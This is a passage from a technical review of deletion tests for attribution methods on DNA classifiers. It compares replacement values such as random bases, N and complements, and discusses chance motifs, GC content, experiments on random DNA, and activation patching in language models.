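Random letters can also form a new motif. Excluding the original letters from the draw does not prevent this and can make it more likely. For example, if a sequence contains GACA and the test replaces the C, a uniform draw from all four letters produces GATA with probability 1/4, but the probability rises to 1/3 if the draw excludes C.

Random replacement can create a given six-letter word by chance. In a window of 251 letters, the length of the promoters in Kurth and colleagues' test, the word can start at 246 places. If every letter is replaced with a uniform draw from the four bases, the word appears at each place with probability 1/4⁶, or 1/4096, so the expected number of occurrences on one strand is 246/4096, or about 0.06.

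The result is very different for CANNTG, a pattern that several proteins bind, where N can be any letter. Only four letters are fixed, so the expected number of occurrences is 246/256, or 0.96. Proteins can bind either strand, and counting both doubles this number for most words, but not for CANNTG. It is its own reverse complement, so each occurrence on one strand is also an occurrence on the other.

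The probability of at least one occurrence, as opposed to the expected count, is about 0.06 for a typical six-letter word and 0.62 for CANNTG. It is harder to calculate because overlapping stretches of DNA are not independent, as *motifDiverge* (2014) notes in a method for comparing motif counts between sequences. AAAAAA has the same expected count as any other six-letter word, but its occurrences cluster, since seven A's in a row contain it twice. Its probability of appearing at least once in the window is therefore about 0.044, compared with 0.058 for a word that cannot overlap itself.

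Tolerated mismatches raise the expected count quickly. A six-letter word has 18 variants with one letter changed and another 135 with two changed. The table gives the expected number of matches per strand in 251 uniform random letters:

| Length of word | Exact match | Up to one mismatch | Up to two mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.1 |

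According to *motifDiverge*, motif models are typically about 7 to 10 letters long, so a single motif may rarely appear by chance, but expected counts add up across motifs. For a model that has learned 100 eight-letter motifs and allows one mismatch in each, a fully random window would contain about nine matches per strand.

Length is only a rough guide to how selective a motif is. Biologists measure selectivity in bits, and a fixed letter contributes 2 bits when all four letters are equally common. In Mrázek and Karls's list, the motif of the *E. coli* protein Fis is 15 letters long but has only 6.9 bits, so it is about as selective as three or four fixed letters. The motif of LexA in the tuberculosis bacterium is 18 letters long and has 22.5 bits, equivalent to about eleven fixed letters. If a model has learned a motif like Fis's, random DNA will often contain matches to it, whereas matches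 to a motif like LexA's will almost never occur.

Partway through a deletion test, many new patterns combine random letters with unchanged neighbours. Replacing ten adjacent letters affects 15 different six-letter stretches, while replacing ten widely scattered letters affects 60, which gives more chances to complete a word. The effect of the substituted letters therefore may not cancel out when a researcher compares two attributions.

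A trained network can respond to patterns that arise this way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), researchers planted one protein's binding motif in each random RNA sequence and trained a network to identify the protein. The network was highly uncertain about some sequences, even though the data contained no deliberate noise. Attribution maps showed that the random background of these sequences happened to contain another protein's motif. Motifs of RNA-binding proteins are typically only four to eight letters long. The researchers solved the problem by switching to DNA-binding proteins, which they say have motifs of 10 to 15 letters.

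### Random DNA in living cells

Biologists have measured how often random DNA acts as a promoter by placing it in front of a stretch of DNA and checking whether the cell copies that stretch into RNA. *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested random sequences of 120 letters in yeast. Depending on the growth medium, 41% or 63% were significantly more active than a control with no promoter. Most were weak, and fewer than 0.03% were significantly more active than the median yeast gene.

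Each random sequence contained an average of 45 matches to the binding sites of 196 yeast proteins, counting both strands. Many of these accidental sites seem to have affected activity. In the richer medium, sequences with a protein's forward-strand site differed significantly in activity from those without it for 111 of the 196 proteins. This fits the earlier finding by de Boer, van Bakel and colleagues (2014), in *A unified model for yeast transcript definition*, that most of the short elements that characterise yeast promoters are enough to start transcription in an otherwise inactive stretch of DNA.

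Three studies tested random DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*. Yona, Alm and Gore (2018), in *Random sequences rapidly evolve into de novo promoters*, put random sequences in place of a natural promoter of the same length. Lagator, Sarikas and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting bacterial promoter function and evolution from random sequences*, randomised only 36 letters and kept inactive DNA on both sides. Fuqua and Wagner (2026), in *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA than from genomic DNA*, tested 17,129 longer sequences. Each study had its own threshold for activity:

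| Study | Cells | Random letters | Threshold for "active" | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yeast, rich medium | 120 | Significantly above a control with no promoter | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues | Yeast, minimal medium | 120 | Significantly above a control with no promoter | 41% |
| Yona and colleagues | *E. coli* | About 100 | Comparable to a functional promoter | About 10% |
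| Lagator and colleagues | *E. coli* | 36 | Brighter than 99% of cells without the fluorescent gene | About 10% |
| Fuqua and Wagner | *E. coli* | 150, of which 45–55% A or T | At least 1.5 on a brightness scale from 1 to 4 | About 13% |

The share of sequences that are active depends on their composition as well as on their length and the threshold. In Fuqua and Wagner's whole library, which averaged 57% A and T, 33% of the sequences were active.

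Changing a single letter can create a promoter. Lagator and colleagues built a model of how the cell's copying machinery binds DNA and applied it to random sequences of 115 letters. It predicts that about 82% of the inactive sequences are one mutation away from measurable activity. However, only about 1.5% of all single-letter changes turn an inactive sequence into an active one.

Real DNA seems less prone to such accidents. When Fuqua and Wagner mutated inactive sequences, a median of 9.2% of the mutants became active if the starting sequence was random, but only 2.9% if it came from the *E. coli* genome. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) suggest in their review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, that evolution may suppress unwanted activity as well as create useful functions. If so, uniform random letters are a poor substitute for ordinary genomic DNA,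 because they contain patterns that selection has partly removed from the genome.

All of these experiments measure what random DNA does in cells. A classifier may ignore a weak promoter that works in a cell, or respond to a word that has no effect in any cell, so the percentages are not estimates of how many random sequences a classifier would call promoters. But the experiments do show that some random DNA is biologically active, so even a model that had learned the biology perfectly would correctly respond to some random replacements.

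### What repeated draws can correct

Averaging over repeated draws reduces the noise. In the additive example, the drop from a single uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Averaging ten independent draws reduces it to 0.5, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.16.

Averaging over test sequences helps in the same way, so a benchmark with thousands of sequences may need only one draw per sequence. A deletion curve for a single sequence needs many more. A researcher comparing two attributions can also generate one full-length random sequence for each repeat and take the replacement letters for both attributions from it. Both curves then end at the same input, and some of the noise cancels.

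Rare patterns with large effects take more draws to average out. If a pattern appears in 6% of fully random windows, ten draws will miss it about 55% of the time. Direct sampling is impractical for much rarer patterns. *Importance Sampling of Word Patterns in DNA and Protein Sequences* (2008) reports a test in which none of 10,000 simulated sequences contained a certain pair of spaced words, although its true probability was about 9 in 100,000. Missing a pattern that rare matters little in a deletion test, because the pattern hardly changes the average output.

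Common patterns cause a different problem, which more draws cannot correct. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if CANNTG occurs anywhere in a 251-letter window and 0 otherwise. If a test replaces all 251 letters with uniformly random ones, none of the original evidence remains except by chance, but the average output is still about 0.62 because random windows often contain the pattern. The average over ten random replacements of the window might be 0.5 or 0.8, and over a million it would be very close to 0.62.

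Whether this figure is an error depends on what "absent" means. If it means that the letters are unknown, and all four are equally likely at every position, then 0.62 is the correct m(S), and the removal effect is only 0.38 because the pattern is so common. If it means that the DNA has no binding site, then m(S) is the model's prediction for such DNA, which is 0, and the removal effect is 1. In that case, the random letters have an average substitution effect of −0.62, which reduces the measured drop from 1 to 0.38.

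The output can shift in either direction. Chance motifs that count as evidence for the class raise it, so the test understates the loss from removal, while those that count against the class lower it. Losing G's and C's also lowers the output of a promoter model that relies on them. Chance motifs may lower transcription in cells too. Fuqua and Wagner found that a typical binding motif had a predicted match in about 26% of their random sequences but only 16% of the genomic ones, yet at equal A and T content, the genomic sequences were about 1.3 times as likely to be active. They think this is most likely because random DNA contains more sites where proteins block transcription.

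Subtracting a suitable control can remove some of the shift that averaging leaves. *Global importance analysis*, a method for measuring how much a motif matters to a DNA model, inserts the motif into many sequences whose other positions vary at random, then subtracts the average output for sequences without the insertion. Chance patterns in the background affect both averages, so a constant shift cancels. But a deletion test compares an intact sequence with a partly random one, so new chance patterns appear only in the partly random sequence. The subtraction also fails when the output saturates. Inserting CANNTG into random DNA raises the imaginary classifier's average output only from 0.62 to 1, although the classifier responds to nothing else.

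## Replacing with the complementary or opposite symbol

Instead of using N's or random draws, a researcher can assign each letter a fixed substitute. For DNA, this is usually the complement, so A becomes T, T becomes A, C becomes G, and G becomes C, each in the same position as the letter it replaces.

Complementing CTGATACC gives GACTATGG. Reading that result backwards gives the reverse complement, GGTATCAG, which is the sequence of the opposite strand and so describes the same piece of DNA as CTGATACC. *Caduceus* (2024) explains that the two strands carry equivalent information and presents DNA models that treat them alike. GACTATGG is a different piece of DNA, and GATA appears on neither of its strands.

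Swapping a letter for its complement always changes it, whereas a uniform random draw leaves one letter in four unchanged. Repeating the test gives the same curve, so there is no need to average over draws. The swap adds no unfamiliar symbol to the input and keeps the share of G and C the same. A laboratory could also synthesise the altered sequence and test it in a cell.

A complemented DNA sequence can still be an unusual input for a model. Complementing turns every CG into GC and every GC into CG, and CG is much rarer than GC in most of the human genome. A long complemented stretch may therefore contain far more CG pairs than ordinary DNA, and a high density of CG pairs is a feature of many human promoters.

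### A contrast with one alternative

In an additive model, the drop at one position is the weight of the original letter minus the weight of its complement. The weights of the other two letters don't affect it. Suppose A and T each have a weight of 3 at some position, and C and G each have a weight of 0. Replacing A with T produces no drop, although the removal effect would be 1.5 if all four letters were equally plausible.

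Features with only two values make the difference between contrast and absence easy to calculate. Take the model

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with each xᵢ equal to −1 or +1

Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, while flipping it from xᵢ to −xᵢ lowers it by 2wᵢxᵢ. If both values are equally likely, zero is their average, so the drop from zeroing is the removal effect. Flipping adds a substitution effect of the same size, because it supplies evidence for the opposite value.

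Doubling every drop stretches the deletion curve but doesn't change which of two attributions scores better. The ranking can change when a feature's two values are not equally likely. If a feature is +1 in 90% of the data, its average is 0.8. For an input where it is +1, the removal effect is 0.2wᵢ, while flipping gives 2wᵢ, ten times as much. For an input where it is −1, flipping gives only about 1.1 times the removal effect. A flipping test therefore exaggerates the importance of common values.

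The result also depends on the coding. If a researcher codes the same features as 0 and 1, setting a feature to 0 flips it if it was 1 and does nothing if it was 0.

When features interact, a second flip can undo the effect of the first. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and both features are +1. Flipping one lowers the output from 1 to −1, but flipping both brings it back to 1. Setting both to zero instead gives 0.

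### Motifs that survive the swap

Complementing a whole motif can likewise leave it in the sequence. *Computing DNA duplex instability profiles efficiently with a two-state model* (Kantorovitz, Rapti and colleagues, 2010) lists the consensus sequences of five core promoter elements, short patterns found near where transcription starts. One is the TATA box, TATAWA, where W means A or T.

The complement of TATATA is ATATAT, whose middle four letters are still TATA. The full motif may reappear, shifted by one place, if the letter just before the replaced stretch is a T or the letter just after it is an A. With random neighbours, this happens 7 times in 16. The other version of the box, TATAAA, becomes ATATTT, which does not contain TATA on either strand.

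The GC box, GGGCGGG, survives the swap for a different reason. It reads the same backwards, so its complement, CCCGCCC, is also its reverse complement, and the swap only moves the motif to the opposite strand. This matters in practice because Kurth and colleagues' explanations for human promoters highlight GC boxes in both of their models.

Whether a model still detects the box depends on how it treats the two strands. *Bio-xLSTM* (2024), which introduces models for DNA, proteins and chemicals, describes two ways to make the output the same for both strands. Developers can train the model on both strands and then add its outputs for a sequence and its reverse complement, or they can build the symmetry into the network. The paper cites earlier evidence that models can fail to learn the equivalence from data, so training on both strands may not be enough by itself. Such a model may give a lower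 output for CCCGCCC, but the drop would partly reflect its uneven treatment of the strands.

A short derivation gives the general condition. Let c stand for complementing a sequence and r for reversing it. The opposite strand of any sequence is its reverse complement, and complementing twice restores the original letters, so the opposite strand of c(x) is r(x). For a model that treats both strands alike,

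f(c(x)) = f(r(x))

Once the test has replaced every letter with its complement, the model's output is the same as for the original sequence spelled backwards. A motif that reads the same backwards therefore survives in place. If the test uses N's instead, all sequences of the same length end up as the same input.

The swap can also create motifs. CTAT becomes GATA, and ATAG becomes TATC, which is GATA on the opposite strand. Unlike motifs that random replacement creates by chance, these appear every time, so repeating the test will not average them out.

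Many motifs allow a choice of letters, so only some versions survive. The table applies the condition to the five promoter elements, assuming the test replaces the whole motif. In the consensus sequences, Y is C or T, R is A or G, S is C or G, V is any letter except T, and N is any letter.

| Element | Consensus | Versions that survive in place on the opposite strand |
|---|---|---|
| GC box | GGGCGGG | The only version |
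| Initiator | YYANWYY | Half, those with A in the fifth position |
| BRE | SSRCGCC | One of eight, CCGCGCC |
| TATA box | TATAWA | None, though TATATA may reappear one place along |
| DPE | RGWYV | None |

The condition here is that the sequence reads the same backwards, which is the everyday meaning of "palindrome". Biologists often use the word for a sequence that equals its reverse complement. CANNTG is a palindrome only in this second sense. Its complement, GTNNAC, reads the same on both strands, so the swap removes the original pattern.

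Ordinary palindromes, which read the same backwards letter for letter, are not rare in DNA. Glidden-Handgis and Wheeler (2024), in *WAS IT A MATch I SAW?*, give a formula by which a random seven-letter stretch is a palindrome with probability 1/64. Seven uniform random draws reproduce a particular seven-letter word with probability only 1/16,384. By their estimate, the longest palindrome in a random 251-letter sequence is about nine letters, which is as long as many motifs. Working mainly with proteins, they also found that sequences match their own reversals better than they match unrelated sequences. If a model treats both DNA strands alike, complementing the whole input is equivalent to reversing it, so a fully complemented input may keep more of the original's patterns than a random one.

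### Composition and other fixed swaps

Replacing letters with their complements doesn't change the output of a model that depends only on the share of G and C. Suppose the model outputs the number of G's and C's. A 251-letter promoter that is 62% G and C scores about 156, however many letters the test complements. Replacing every letter with a uniformly random one would lower the score to about 126. With complements, the deletion curve is flat for every attribution, including one that correctly ranks the G's and C's first.

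The four letters can form pairs in only two other ways, and both change the share of G and C. The last column of the table uses the weights from the earlier additive example (A = 3, C = 0, G = 2, T = −1).

| Swap | 62% G and C becomes | GGGCGGG becomes | TATATA becomes | Drop when the original is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with T, C with G | 62% | CCCGCCC | ATATAT | 4 |
| A with G, C with T | 38% | AAATAAA | CGCGCG | 1 |
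| A with C, G with T | 38% | TTTATTT | GCGCGC | 3 |

Both alternatives remove the GC box and the TATA box, but they also push a promoter's G and C content past the 48% average of the other class in Kurth and colleagues' data. A model that uses composition would then receive evidence against "promoter", not just lose evidence for it.

These swaps can also miss motifs. For example, swapping A with C and G with T turns GGAA, the core of the sites that ETS-family proteins bind, into TTCC, which is GGAA on the opposite strand. Running all three swaps would reveal such cases. At a single position, the average of the three drops also equals the average drop from replacing the letter with a random different one, here 8/3.

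Swapping A with G and C with T is probably the least disruptive choice. Biologists call these changes transitions, and all other letter changes transversions. *Transversions have larger regulatory effects than transitions* (Guo, McDowell and colleagues, 2017) found that transitions disrupt binding motifs less. Across natural variants of regulatory DNA, each additional transversion was associated with about twice as large a change in activity as each additional transition, although both effects were modest. Complementing produces only transversions, as does swapping A with C and G with T, and the study does not rank these two swaps.

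Kosicki, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis Sensitivity Mapping of Human Enhancers In Vivo*, nevertheless used transitions to destroy binding sites in living mice. They divided seven human enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of distant genes, into blocks of 12 letters and swapped every letter in one or more blocks. In the functional cores of the enhancers, changing a block reduced or abolished activity in 60% of cases, increased it or caused activity in new places in 9%, and had no visible effect in 31%. The team attributes the gains to the loss of sites where proteins repress activity, but a swap that accidentally created an activating site could have the same effect. Some blocks with no visible effect may contain motifs that tolerate transitions. Further checks of the swapping scheme led to only minor corrections.

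Because the altered sequences were real DNA, Kosicki and colleagues could compare the models' responses with those of the mice. They trained models to predict how accessible DNA is to proteins and applied the same swaps to the models' inputs. For five of the seven enhancers, the best-fitting model's predictions agreed fairly well with the changes in the mice, with R² between 0.50 and 0.79.

A fixed swap replaces each letter the same way regardless of the motif. In *Functional cis-regulatory modules encoded by mouse-specific endogenous retrovirus*, Sundaram and colleagues (2017) instead chose the least informative letter at each important position of a motif.

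### Inverted pixels and time series

Pixel flipping, the original deletion test, replaced pixels with their opposite values. Bach and colleagues could do this by multiplying pixels by −1 because nearly all pixels in their handwritten digits were close to black or white. A mid-grey pixel has a value near zero, so flipping it hardly changes it. Bach and colleagues did not recommend the method for photographs and suggested using different masks for different categories, because a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road.

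Coding the pixels from −1 to +1 also let the test measure the effect of blank areas. If white were 0, setting a white pixel to zero would change nothing, even where a blank area distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

In another experiment, they computed which pixels of a 3 counted against its being an 8 and flipped those first. At some intermediate stages, the network classified the image as an 8. The same procedure was less successful at turning a 4 into a 9, because it produced a noisy blob on top of a stick. Flipping pixels one by one can therefore produce another valid digit or an image unlike any digit. In later pixel-flipping experiments, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps from the surrounding image instead.

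Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) studied time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They defined the inverse of a value as the maximum minus that value. They changed the points that an attribution ranked highest, for example the top 10%, and compared the result with changing the same number of random points. The table shows the average change in accuracy over ten datasets, using the best of five attribution methods in each case.

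| Network | Zero, random points | Zero, best attribution | Inverse, random points | Inverse, best attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-based | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

For the convolutional network, inverting random points did almost as much damage as inverting the points chosen by the best attribution, so the test barely distinguished the two. Setting the points to zero instead produced a large gap. Inversion worked better on the other two networks, where inverting the points chosen by the best attribution did much more damage than inverting random ones.

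The formula may explain part of the damage. In a series that runs from −2 to 2, it turns −2 into 4, far outside the original range. Subtracting each value from the sum of the maximum and the minimum would avoid this, because −2 would become 2. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), used seven alterations. Two were inversions, one of single points and the other of whole intervals.

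### Contrasting words

Text has no fixed pairs like A and T, but researchers can choose a contrasting word for a particular question. They do this in activation patching, a technique for finding which internal parts of a model produce an answer. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves its internal values, and runs it on an altered prompt while copying in some of the saved values. If the original answer returns, the parts those values came from probably matter for it.

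Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways to alter the prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words. The other, symmetric token replacement, swaps these words for related ones with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Like complementing DNA, this keeps the positions aligned and uses only familiar symbols. The new prompt is also an ordinary sentence, whereas complementing a stretch of DNA may produce an unnatural sequence.

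In GPT-2 XL, a group of layers around the 16th appeared especially important for recalling facts when noise was used, with a peak two to five times as high as under symmetric replacement. To see why the results might differ, Zhang and Nanda examined a smaller model on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain parts of the model normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the roles of the two names were swapped, the attention pattern stayed the same but with the names reversed. With noise, the attention was split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda consider this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal working, and they recommend symmetric replacement where possible.

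Replacing a word with a contrasting one tests only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not those that identify a political leader or make the answer a country, since these work the same way in both prompts. Similarly, complementing DNA leaves the share of G and C unchanged, so the test cannot show whether the model uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several different contrasts if necessary.

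The researcher also has to decide what counts as a contrast. The Eiffel Tower could be replaced with the Colosseum or the Louvre, but the Louvre would leave the answer "Paris" unchanged. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a model that writes mathematical formulas, uses two opposite rules for replacing an operator such as sine. One substitutes the most closely related operator, while the other averages over unrelated alternatives.

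Proteins have no natural complement either, because their 20 amino acids do not form pairs. Biologists often substitute alanine, a small amino acid, to find out which parts of a protein matter. *A FYVE zinc finger domain protein specifically links mRNA transport to endosome trafficking* replaced ten amino acids at a time with a fixed block of seven alanines, two serines and a threonine. The block included serines and a threonine because ten alanines in a row might have interfered with the cell's production of the protein. Unlike a complement, a fixed block leaves a position unchanged wherever the original already has the same amino acid.

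## Experiments on DNA classifiers

Kurth and colleagues ran deletion tests with unknown, random and complementary letters as replacements, using the same models and attributions each time. They mainly wanted to know whether explanations of DNABERT-2 are as reliable as those of convolutional networks, so they comment only briefly on how the three replacements differ.

### Three substitutes on promoters and enhancers

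The two datasets come from *Genomic benchmarks*, a public collection for testing DNA classifiers. One has 36,131 human sequences, each 251 letters long. Just over half are promoters without a TATA box, and the rest are random stretches of protein-coding DNA. The other has 6,914 fruit fly sequences with a median length of 2,142 letters. Half are enhancers.

DNABERT-2 reached an accuracy of 94% on the promoters, and the convolutional network reached 84.6%. On the enhancers, the collection's own convolutional network reached only 58.6%. Kurth and colleagues replaced it with DeepSTARR, a network designed for fruit fly DNA, which reached 77%, close to DNABERT-2's 78%.

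They computed the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output, dividing each neuron's share of the output among its inputs until it reaches the DNA letters. Attention layers complicate the division because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. For DNABERT-2 they therefore used AttnLRP, a variant that divides a product's share of the output equally among its factors.

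DNABERT-2 adds a special token at each end of the sequence, and these two received by far the most relevance. Kurth and colleagues left them out and rescaled the relevance of the rest, since neither represents DNA. The deletion test therefore measures only how well AttnLRP ranks the remaining tokens.

The experiments replaced 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the positions, or about 3, 13, 25, 50 and 126 letters of a promoter, in both orders. The reported results are for the positive class. The curves for the negative class were flat because these models detect patterns, and damaging a sequence that has none rarely makes it look like a promoter or an enhancer.

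| Replacement value | Result when replacing the most important positions first |
|---|---|
| Unknown | DNABERT-2's score generally fell further than the convolutional network's |
| Complement | DNABERT-2's score generally fell further |
| Random | At 50%, the convolutional network's score fell slightly further |

On the enhancers, the convolutional network was more sensitive when only a few letters changed, but this difference disappeared as more letters changed. Replacing up to 20% of the positions, starting with the least important, changed both models' scores only a little. Kurth and colleagues conclude that the attributions are similarly faithful for the two kinds of model.

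When they describe the reversal at 50%, they repeat their warning that random letters may reintroduce patterns, but they did not measure how often this happens. The warning is reasonable, especially for the enhancers. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that in fruit fly embryos, random DNA readily switches on a test gene in the middle and late stages of development, though rarely in the early ones. But both models received random letters, so reintroduced patterns could explain the reversal only if they raised DNABERT-2's score more than the convolutional network's. Nobody has checked whether they do.

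The larger drops for DNABERT-2 with the other two substitutes are also hard to interpret, because DNABERT-2 may react more strongly to any change. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* found that changing 10% of the letters disturbed the representations of the three-letter version of the original DNABERT about as much as changing 1% disturbed DNABERT-2's. The least-important-first runs are some evidence against this explanation, since if DNABERT-2's output changed a lot whatever the position, it should have done so in those runs too.

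### A check on GC content

Composition could also contribute to the result with random letters. This is a possibility that follows from the dataset's averages, and Kurth and colleagues do not test it. The promoters average 62% G and C and the negatives 48%, so replacing half of a promoter with uniform random letters gives

0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 50% = 56%

This moves the promoter's GC content almost halfway to that of the negatives. Replacing letters with their complements leaves it at 62%. Replacing them with N's halves the total number of G's and C's, but on average 62% of the remaining known letters are still G or C.

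This calculation assumes that the replaced half has the same composition as the whole promoter. An attribution for a promoter model may well rank G's and C's higher. *Characterizing Promoter and Enhancer Sequences by a Deep Learning Method* looked at the positions that mattered most to a convolutional network. In one set of promoters, 74% of these positions were G or C, against 61% of the promoters' letters overall. In another set the figures were 68% and 63%. The study selected positions above a threshold instead of the top half, so the last two rows of this table are only rough guides for the promoters in the deletion test:

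| G and C in the top-ranked half | After replacing that half at random | After replacing the other half at random |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 68% | 53% | 59% |
| 74% | 50% | 62% |

In the last row, random replacement in most-important-first order removes nearly all of the difference in composition between promoters and negatives, while the opposite order leaves the difference unchanged. A model that used only GC content would therefore show a large gap between the two orders, and the attribution's good score would be justified because the model did rely on the G's and C's.

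Composition could explain the reversal at 50% if the convolutional network relies on GC content more than DNABERT-2 does. Drawing the random letters with 62% G and C would test this. If the convolutional network's extra drop disappeared, composition would be the likely cause. The test matters because chance motifs and lost GC content can push a promoter's score in opposite directions, so a moderate drop with random letters might result from two large effects that partly cancel.

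### Deleting with N on three models

Zhou and colleagues used only N as the replacement value, describing it as neutral. They fine-tuned DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3, which combines convolution with attention, to predict whether each of five proteins binds a stretch of human DNA. They intended CTCF and MAX as easy cases with strong motifs. SP1 favours DNA rich in G and C, and TBP favours DNA rich in A and T, so a model might succeed on either by using base composition. GATA1's short, variable motif tests how precisely an attribution can locate a binding site.

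The training data had about 289,000 sequences. Zhou and colleagues kept all of chromosome 9 for testing, so that the models could not score well by recognising nearby DNA. They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at others.

For CTCF on NTv3, the deletion curve fell most steeply when letters were replaced in the order given by in silico mutagenesis. LIME and integrated gradients came next, and the curve fell most slowly for DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. But for most of the five proteins, integrated gradients had the lowest area under the deletion curve. The insertion test, which started from a sequence of N's, gave similar results, but it is not an independent check on the choice of N because it uses the same replacement value.

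Some of the models were also too inaccurate for the deletion test to be informative. NTv3 classified 85–95% of the test sequences correctly, but DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7% correctly for MAX. If a model has barely learned the task, a flat deletion curve is little evidence against an attribution method.

The areas near 1.0 for SP1 and TBP on NTv3 are more puzzling, because that model performs well on both. Growth in the number of tokens is an unlikely cause, since each NTv3 token is a single letter. But special symbols can still have surprising effects on the model. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it predicts a masked letter. With only that letter masked, the larger version of NTv3 further trained on biological measurements had a loss of 2.199 bits, worse than the 2 bits for a uniform guess. Masking another 12% of the letters improved the loss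 to 1.375 bits, even though it removed information.

Replacing letters with other letters did not give this benefit. Masks in an unrelated sequence helped when Bjerregaard and colleagues transferred the resulting internal representation to the sequence of interest. They suggest that masks may help indicate which task the model should perform, because NTv3 was trained on masked or altered sequences for language modelling and on clean ones for biological measurements.

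This result shows that a special symbol can change how a DNA model treats the rest of the sequence, in addition to hiding information. It does not explain the SP1 and TBP scores, because predicting a letter is a different task from predicting binding, and MASK is a different symbol from N.

### Sequences with nothing original left

In their reanalysis of the audit, Han and Kim ran a simple check that the deletion curves had lacked. They compared a model's score for the original sequences with its scores when every letter was N and when every letter was random:

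| Protein | Original | All N | All random | Drop with N | Drop with random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.303 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.060 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.232 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.032 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.012 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.983 | 0.558 | −0.238 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.946 | 0.717 | −0.029 |

Replacing letters with N fails for CTCF. The model still predicts binding when every letter is N, so the two ends of the deletion curve are only 0.2 apart. For the other four proteins, N gives a large drop, but random DNA fails. The model scores random DNA above 0.7 for all four, and for TBP and SP1 it scores random DNA higher than the real binding sites.

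Random letters did better than the other substitute in the CTCF tests but worse in the MAX tests, so neither is a safe default, even for a single type of task.

A low score on an all-N sequence doesn't show that N is neutral either. For MAX, the score of 0.032 could mean that the model finds no evidence of binding, or that it treats N's as strong evidence against binding. Comparing this score with the model's average for real sequences that the protein does not bind would help distinguish the two. If that average were 0.2, for example, the N's would be lowering the score more than missing evidence alone would.

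A second problem with the CTCF curve is that masking more letters sometimes raises the classifier's score. Suppose an attribution correctly ranks the motif first. The classifier's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 (an invented value) once the motif is masked, then rises to 0.6 as N's replace the rest of the sequence. As with repeated UNKs in text, this rise worsens the attribution's score. How early the rise begins depends on the order in which the remaining letters are masked, even though none of them matter to the prediction. Two attributions that both rank the motif first can therefore get different scores.

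Han and Kim conclude that the area does not measure faithfulness in this case. CTCF is also the only one of the five proteins for which they could not distinguish the effect of deletion from zero. This may be due more to the particular model than to CTCF, because the audit's CTCF curves on NTv3 did separate the attribution methods early on.

With DNABERT-2, the fourfold increase in the number of tokens also affects the curve. If a token of ordinary DNA averages five letters, a 512-letter sequence has about 100 tokens, and the version with 300 N's has about 400. If each N is a token, the other 100 or so tokens cover the remaining 212 letters, at about two letters each. The replacement has therefore removed most of the tokens familiar to the model, including many in which no important letter was replaced.

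The growth probably also affects attention, which DNABERT-2 adjusts according to the distance between tokens. Two letters that were 50 places apart started about 10 tokens apart, and may end up about 40 tokens apart although neither has moved. This could make it harder for the model to connect them, even if both are still intact.

Kurth and colleagues replace whole tokens but keep the number of replaced letters equal. Han and Kim say such a comparison requires this control, and they criticise the audit for leaving it out.

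### Why random DNA can look like a binding site

The high scores for random DNA could come from chance motifs or from composition. Chance motifs seem most plausible for GATA1, because GATA should appear about four times in 512 uniform random letters, counting both strands. But GATA1 has the lowest random score of the four proteins that fail.

MAX's score on random DNA is harder to explain this way. MAX typically binds CACGTG, and only about 12% of random 512-letter sequences contain an exact copy, far too few to account for a typical score of 0.861. The model may also give high scores to looser matches, which are common in random DNA. But these are also common in the real sequences that MAX does not bind, and the model has to score those lower. Han and Kim's HyenaDNA models for MAX scored a bound sequence higher than an unbound one about 95% of the time. If the model that produced the 0.861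 score is equally good, random DNA must differ from the unbound sequences in some way that raises its score.

The share of G and C (GC content) is probably not the main difference. Han and Kim matched their negatives to the positives on GC content, and a classifier that used nothing else scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on the same pairwise measure, where 0.5 is chance. If the models learned from these negatives, GC content would have helped them little in telling the two groups apart.

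Matching GC content does not control for other kinds of composition. Fewer than 1% of neighbouring letter pairs in the human genome are CG, so a typical 512-letter stretch has about five of these pairs or fewer, while uniform random DNA has about 32. Since many human promoters are also rich in CG pairs, a model could have learned to associate a high density of them with binding, at least for proteins that bind mostly near promoters. Random DNA would then look like a promoter to the model even if it contained no motif. This fits the result for TBP, which has the highest random score even though the TATA box contains only A's and T's. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and random DNA also differs from the genome in other ways, such as having no repeated elements.

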